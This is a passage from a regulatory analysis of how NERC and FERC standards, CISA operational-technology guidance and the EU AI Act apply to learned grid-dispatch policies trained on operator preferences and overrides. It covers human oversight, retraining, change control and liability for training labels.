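The rules on staff training have a similar gap for people who label segments or fit a reward model. In *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014), FERC approved PER-005-2, which added a category called "Operations Support Personnel" for people who coordinate outages or set operating limits in direct support of real-time work. Labelling segments or fitting a reward model does not alone put someone in that category.

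Regulators' main work on AI in 2026 concerned its use of electricity. In July, FERC told NERC to prepare mandatory standards for data centres and other computational loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). NERC submitted a proposal in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Such standards treat AI as a large customer of the grid rather than as its controller. There appears to be no NERC standard for learned controllers. NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations in 2024, but its white papers are not binding.

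### Control-room data and cyber security

According to a post on Energy Central, NERC's cyber security standards (the CIP series) mostly predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it. They still apply to the computers that run a policy, with stricter requirements for systems that could do more harm if compromised. In a rule published in March, FERC (2026) noted that most grid computer systems fall into the low-impact tier, which has fewer requirements. A policy controlling a large transmission grid would normally fall into a stricter tier.

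The CIP series restricts who may handle some control-room records but does not prohibit training on them. CIP-011 requires organisations to protect information that could help someone break into or threaten their control systems, and CIP-012 requires them to protect real-time data sent between control centres. CIP-011 may not cover a bare record of line flows, but it probably covers a labelling package that includes network diagrams and device addresses, so only people with authorised access could label the segments in it. Sending the same package to a language model on an outside company's servers would raise the same problem, which makes language models less convenient as stand-ins for operators.

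*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives more specific, voluntary guidance on using AI in operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. CISA, the US cyber security agency, wrote it with eight other agencies, including those of Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

CISA warns that a model can retain traces of measurements, such as voltages, long after the original data would have disappeared. Deleting an old log therefore doesn't necessarily remove its contents from a policy trained on it. CISA also prefers designs that send data out of the control network without giving outside software lasting access back in. Preference training suits this well, because operators can label exported segments and the policy can learn in a simulator elsewhere. To control equipment directly, however,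 the finished policy would have to run inside the control network, and every retraining would require bringing in a new file.

The guidance advises infrastructure owners to limit AI's active control without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them, but it does not define that limit. An advisory tool easily meets this standard. A policy that controls equipment directly could come close to meeting it if a safety threshold brought in an operator before the situation became urgent, but five-minute approval of every action would defeat much of the purpose of automation. The guidance is firmer about language models, which it says should almost certainly not make safety decisions. That counts against letting a language model choose switching actions, as Chehade and Zhu's did in simulation, without a conventional check.

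CISA and its partners also recommend moving from test equipment to realistic non-production systems before any test on live equipment, and setting thresholds at which control returns to conventional software. They want logs to identify the AI separately from any human user. This helps preference learning because, if the policy's switching were logged under the operator on shift, the next round of training would treat the policy's own actions as an expert's demonstrations.

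### Is a dispatch policy a "safety component"?

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Under Annex III, these systems include AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

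As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A policy that switches transmission lines directly probably meets the second condition, since a bad action could cut power to a hospital. But the Act's explanatory recitals describe safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it and are "not necessary in order for the system to function", such as water-pressure monitors and fire-alarm controls. A grid can't work unless its generators are dispatched, so the developer of a dispatch policy could argue that the policy is not a safety component.

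That argument could have the odd result that the Act's rules for safety components cover neither the learned policy nor the safety filter. The policy would be exempt because it isn't a safety component. The filter fits the recital better, since its only purpose is protection, but a filter that simulates an action and compares the flows with fixed limits may not be AI under the Act, which excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A system operator would be unwise to rely on this argument, because the definition in the Act's articles carries more legal weight than the recital.

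An advisory tool has a better case for lighter treatment. The Act exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk and, for example, performs only a preparatory task for a human decision. A tool like GridOptions, whose plans an operator studies the evening before, might qualify, but its developer would have to document why. A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption. This could affect reward models with a personal correction for each operator, since European data-protection law defines profiling to include automated analysis of someone's preferences or performance at work. Software that scores operators' consistency could also fall under a separate high-risk category for AI that evaluates workers.

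### What the high-risk duties require

The Act splits its duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. A system operator that builds a policy for its own control room is both provider and deployer.

Article 9 requires providers to manage risk throughout a system's life and to test the system against metrics and probability thresholds they set in advance. A provider could not simply train 25 policies and keep the one that looked best. For a grid policy, the thresholds might cover N-1 violations and survival after forced outages, but the Act does not set their values. The provider decides what risk of a blackout is acceptable, and the authorities can challenge that decision.

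Article 10's rules on training data cover labelling, including preference labels, and require the provider to state its assumptions about what the data measure. A team that trained on overrides would have to write down that it takes an override to mean disapproval and an acceptance to mean approval. The second assumption would be hard to defend, given the evidence that operators accept more when they are tired, busy or trusting. The data must also be sufficiently representative of the intended use. If the policy has to act in emergencies, a dataset without emergencies is unlikely to meet that requirement.

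Under Article 12, the system must automatically log events that help to identify risks and trace its operation. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. An override logged in March could still influence a policy in December, after those six months have passed. NERC requires staffing evidence to be kept for three years or since the last audit, whichever is longer, but work schedules would not explain why the policy chose an action. To investigate old labels, engineers would need to keep them for as long as any policy trained on them is in use.

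Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, watch for failures, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. It does not require them to approve each action. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks and autonomy. A grid that is already collapsing may have no safe state, so the provider would have to design the handover to human operators to work before the collapse begins.

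Under the same article, overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak remedy, given the evidence that practice and instructions don't reliably prevent complacency. A provider would get better evidence that oversight works by planting errors in labelling sessions, although the Act doesn't require this.

For systems that continue to learn after they enter service, Article 15 requires providers to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to address any feedback loop that remains. One such loop arises when operators accept short switching plans without checking them and the policy drifts towards proposing them. The article leaves the choice of remedy to the provider, who could break this loop by having plans compared blind and away from the control room.

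### Monthly retraining against a frozen policy

Suppose a system operator has two policies that directly open and close substation couplers, both running under the same safety filter. Engineers retrain one every month on the previous month's overrides. They trained the other in a simulator on comparisons that operators made off shift, then froze its weights. The table assumes that the AI Act classes both as high-risk.

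| Issue | Retrained monthly on overrides | Trained offline and frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Certified operator on duty (PER-003) | Yes | Yes |
| Change control (CIP-010) | Unclear for new weights, twelve times a year | At installation and when the software changes |
| Review as a remedial action scheme, if PRC-012 applies | Four-month review is longer than the retraining interval | One review before use |
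| Feedback-loop duty (Article 15) | Probably applies | Probably doesn't apply |
| New conformity assessment (Article 43) | Depends on what the original assessment allowed | Not needed while the system and its purpose stay the same |

In North America, the hardest issue is whether new weights count as a change. CIP-010 requires organisations to track and authorise changes to the configuration of important grid computers. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that sells security services to utilities, warns that a vendor's model update can alter the advice an operator sees without changing the recorded baseline. A new weight file could do the same if the baseline lists only software versions, ports and patches. Even when a change goes through the process, the tests mainly cover security controls, so a policy could pass them and still choose worse topologies than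 its predecessor.

TOP-001 offers a partial safeguard by requiring that operators have the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of control and monitoring equipment. In 2003, FirstEnergy's computer staff restarted a server without checking with the control room whether its alarms worked. An operator should be able to refuse an update during a storm if installing the new weights takes a controller out of service, but it is less clear that this authority applies if the software swaps the weights without interruption.

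In the EU, a high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it enters service. For infrastructure, the provider carries this out without an outside body. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which broadly means a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. For a system that continues to learn, changes do not count if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

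Monthly retraining can therefore be lawful without a new assessment each month, if the provider describes it beforehand. The provider can't know in advance how operators' overrides will change the policy, so the plan would have to set limits on the result. It could fix the policy's inputs and available actions, require every version to pass the same emergency scenarios, and require the previous version to be restored after a failure. Whether such limits make a change "pre-determined" is open to interpretation.

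The bounds should refer to the version that the provider originally assessed. If each version may perform up to 1% worse than the last, twelve retrainings can leave

$$0.99^{12} \approx 0.886$$

of the original performance, a loss of 11% with no single step outside the plan.

Operating experience can't replace these tests. Even ten years without a severe failure would be weak evidence that a policy is safe, and each version runs for only a month.

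Freezing the weights makes approval easier, but the policy will eventually need retraining. The grid gains lines and solar parks, and learned controllers can act very differently on unfamiliar layouts. Providers must keep monitoring a high-risk system after it enters service, and CISA's guidance warns about models losing accuracy as conditions change. Retraining once or twice a year, with comparisons collected off shift and a full set of tests, would satisfy both regimes more easily than monthly updates from overrides.

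The Act may also give system operators a reason to delay retraining. As adopted, it generally exempts high-risk systems already in service when its duties begin, until their design changes significantly. A policy frozen before 2 December 2027 could run for years without being subject to those duties. A system operator that bought its policy from a vendor and later modified it substantially would take on the provider's duties.

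### Who answers for an old label?

Suppose an operator preferred a certain coupler setting in March, a policy learned from her choice, and in December the policy opened that coupler and caused an outage. Neither NERC's standards nor the AI Act gives her a legal role as a labeller. NERC's standards apply to organisations, so any penalty would fall on the company. Under the AI Act, the provider is responsible for the quality of the training data, including the labels.

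The operator on shift in December is in a more awkward position. If the rule about uncertified staff extended to software by analogy, he would be ultimately responsible for an action that reflected a colleague's judgement from nine months earlier, and he might not know that she had labelled anything. Oversight would be fairer if the screen showed which past cases most influenced a proposal, but neither regime specifically requires this.

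Separate rules govern compensation. A revised EU directive on product liability applies to products that enter the market or service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. A company that develops software for its own use counts as a manufacturer. Courts can consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. The directive covers injury and damage to private property, but not purely economic loss, so a factory that lost a day's production would have to rely on national law or its contract. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. In the United States, compensation claims largely depend on state law and utilities' terms of service, and those terms often limit liability for ordinary negligence.

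Proving that one person's labels caused the action would be difficult. If she supplied 60 of 2,400 comparisons, engineers could remove them and retrain. But training runs differ by chance, so engineers would need many runs with her labels and many without before they could attribute a different action to those labels.

Fear of blame could bias the labels before any court case. An operator who expected investigators to read her comparisons might always choose the plan easiest to defend, even when she thought another was better for the grid. The organization running the grid could reduce that risk by agreeing with staff, before collecting any data, that a comparison is advice to engineers, not an operating command, and that an honest label will not lead to discipline. Such an agreement would not bind a court or regulator.
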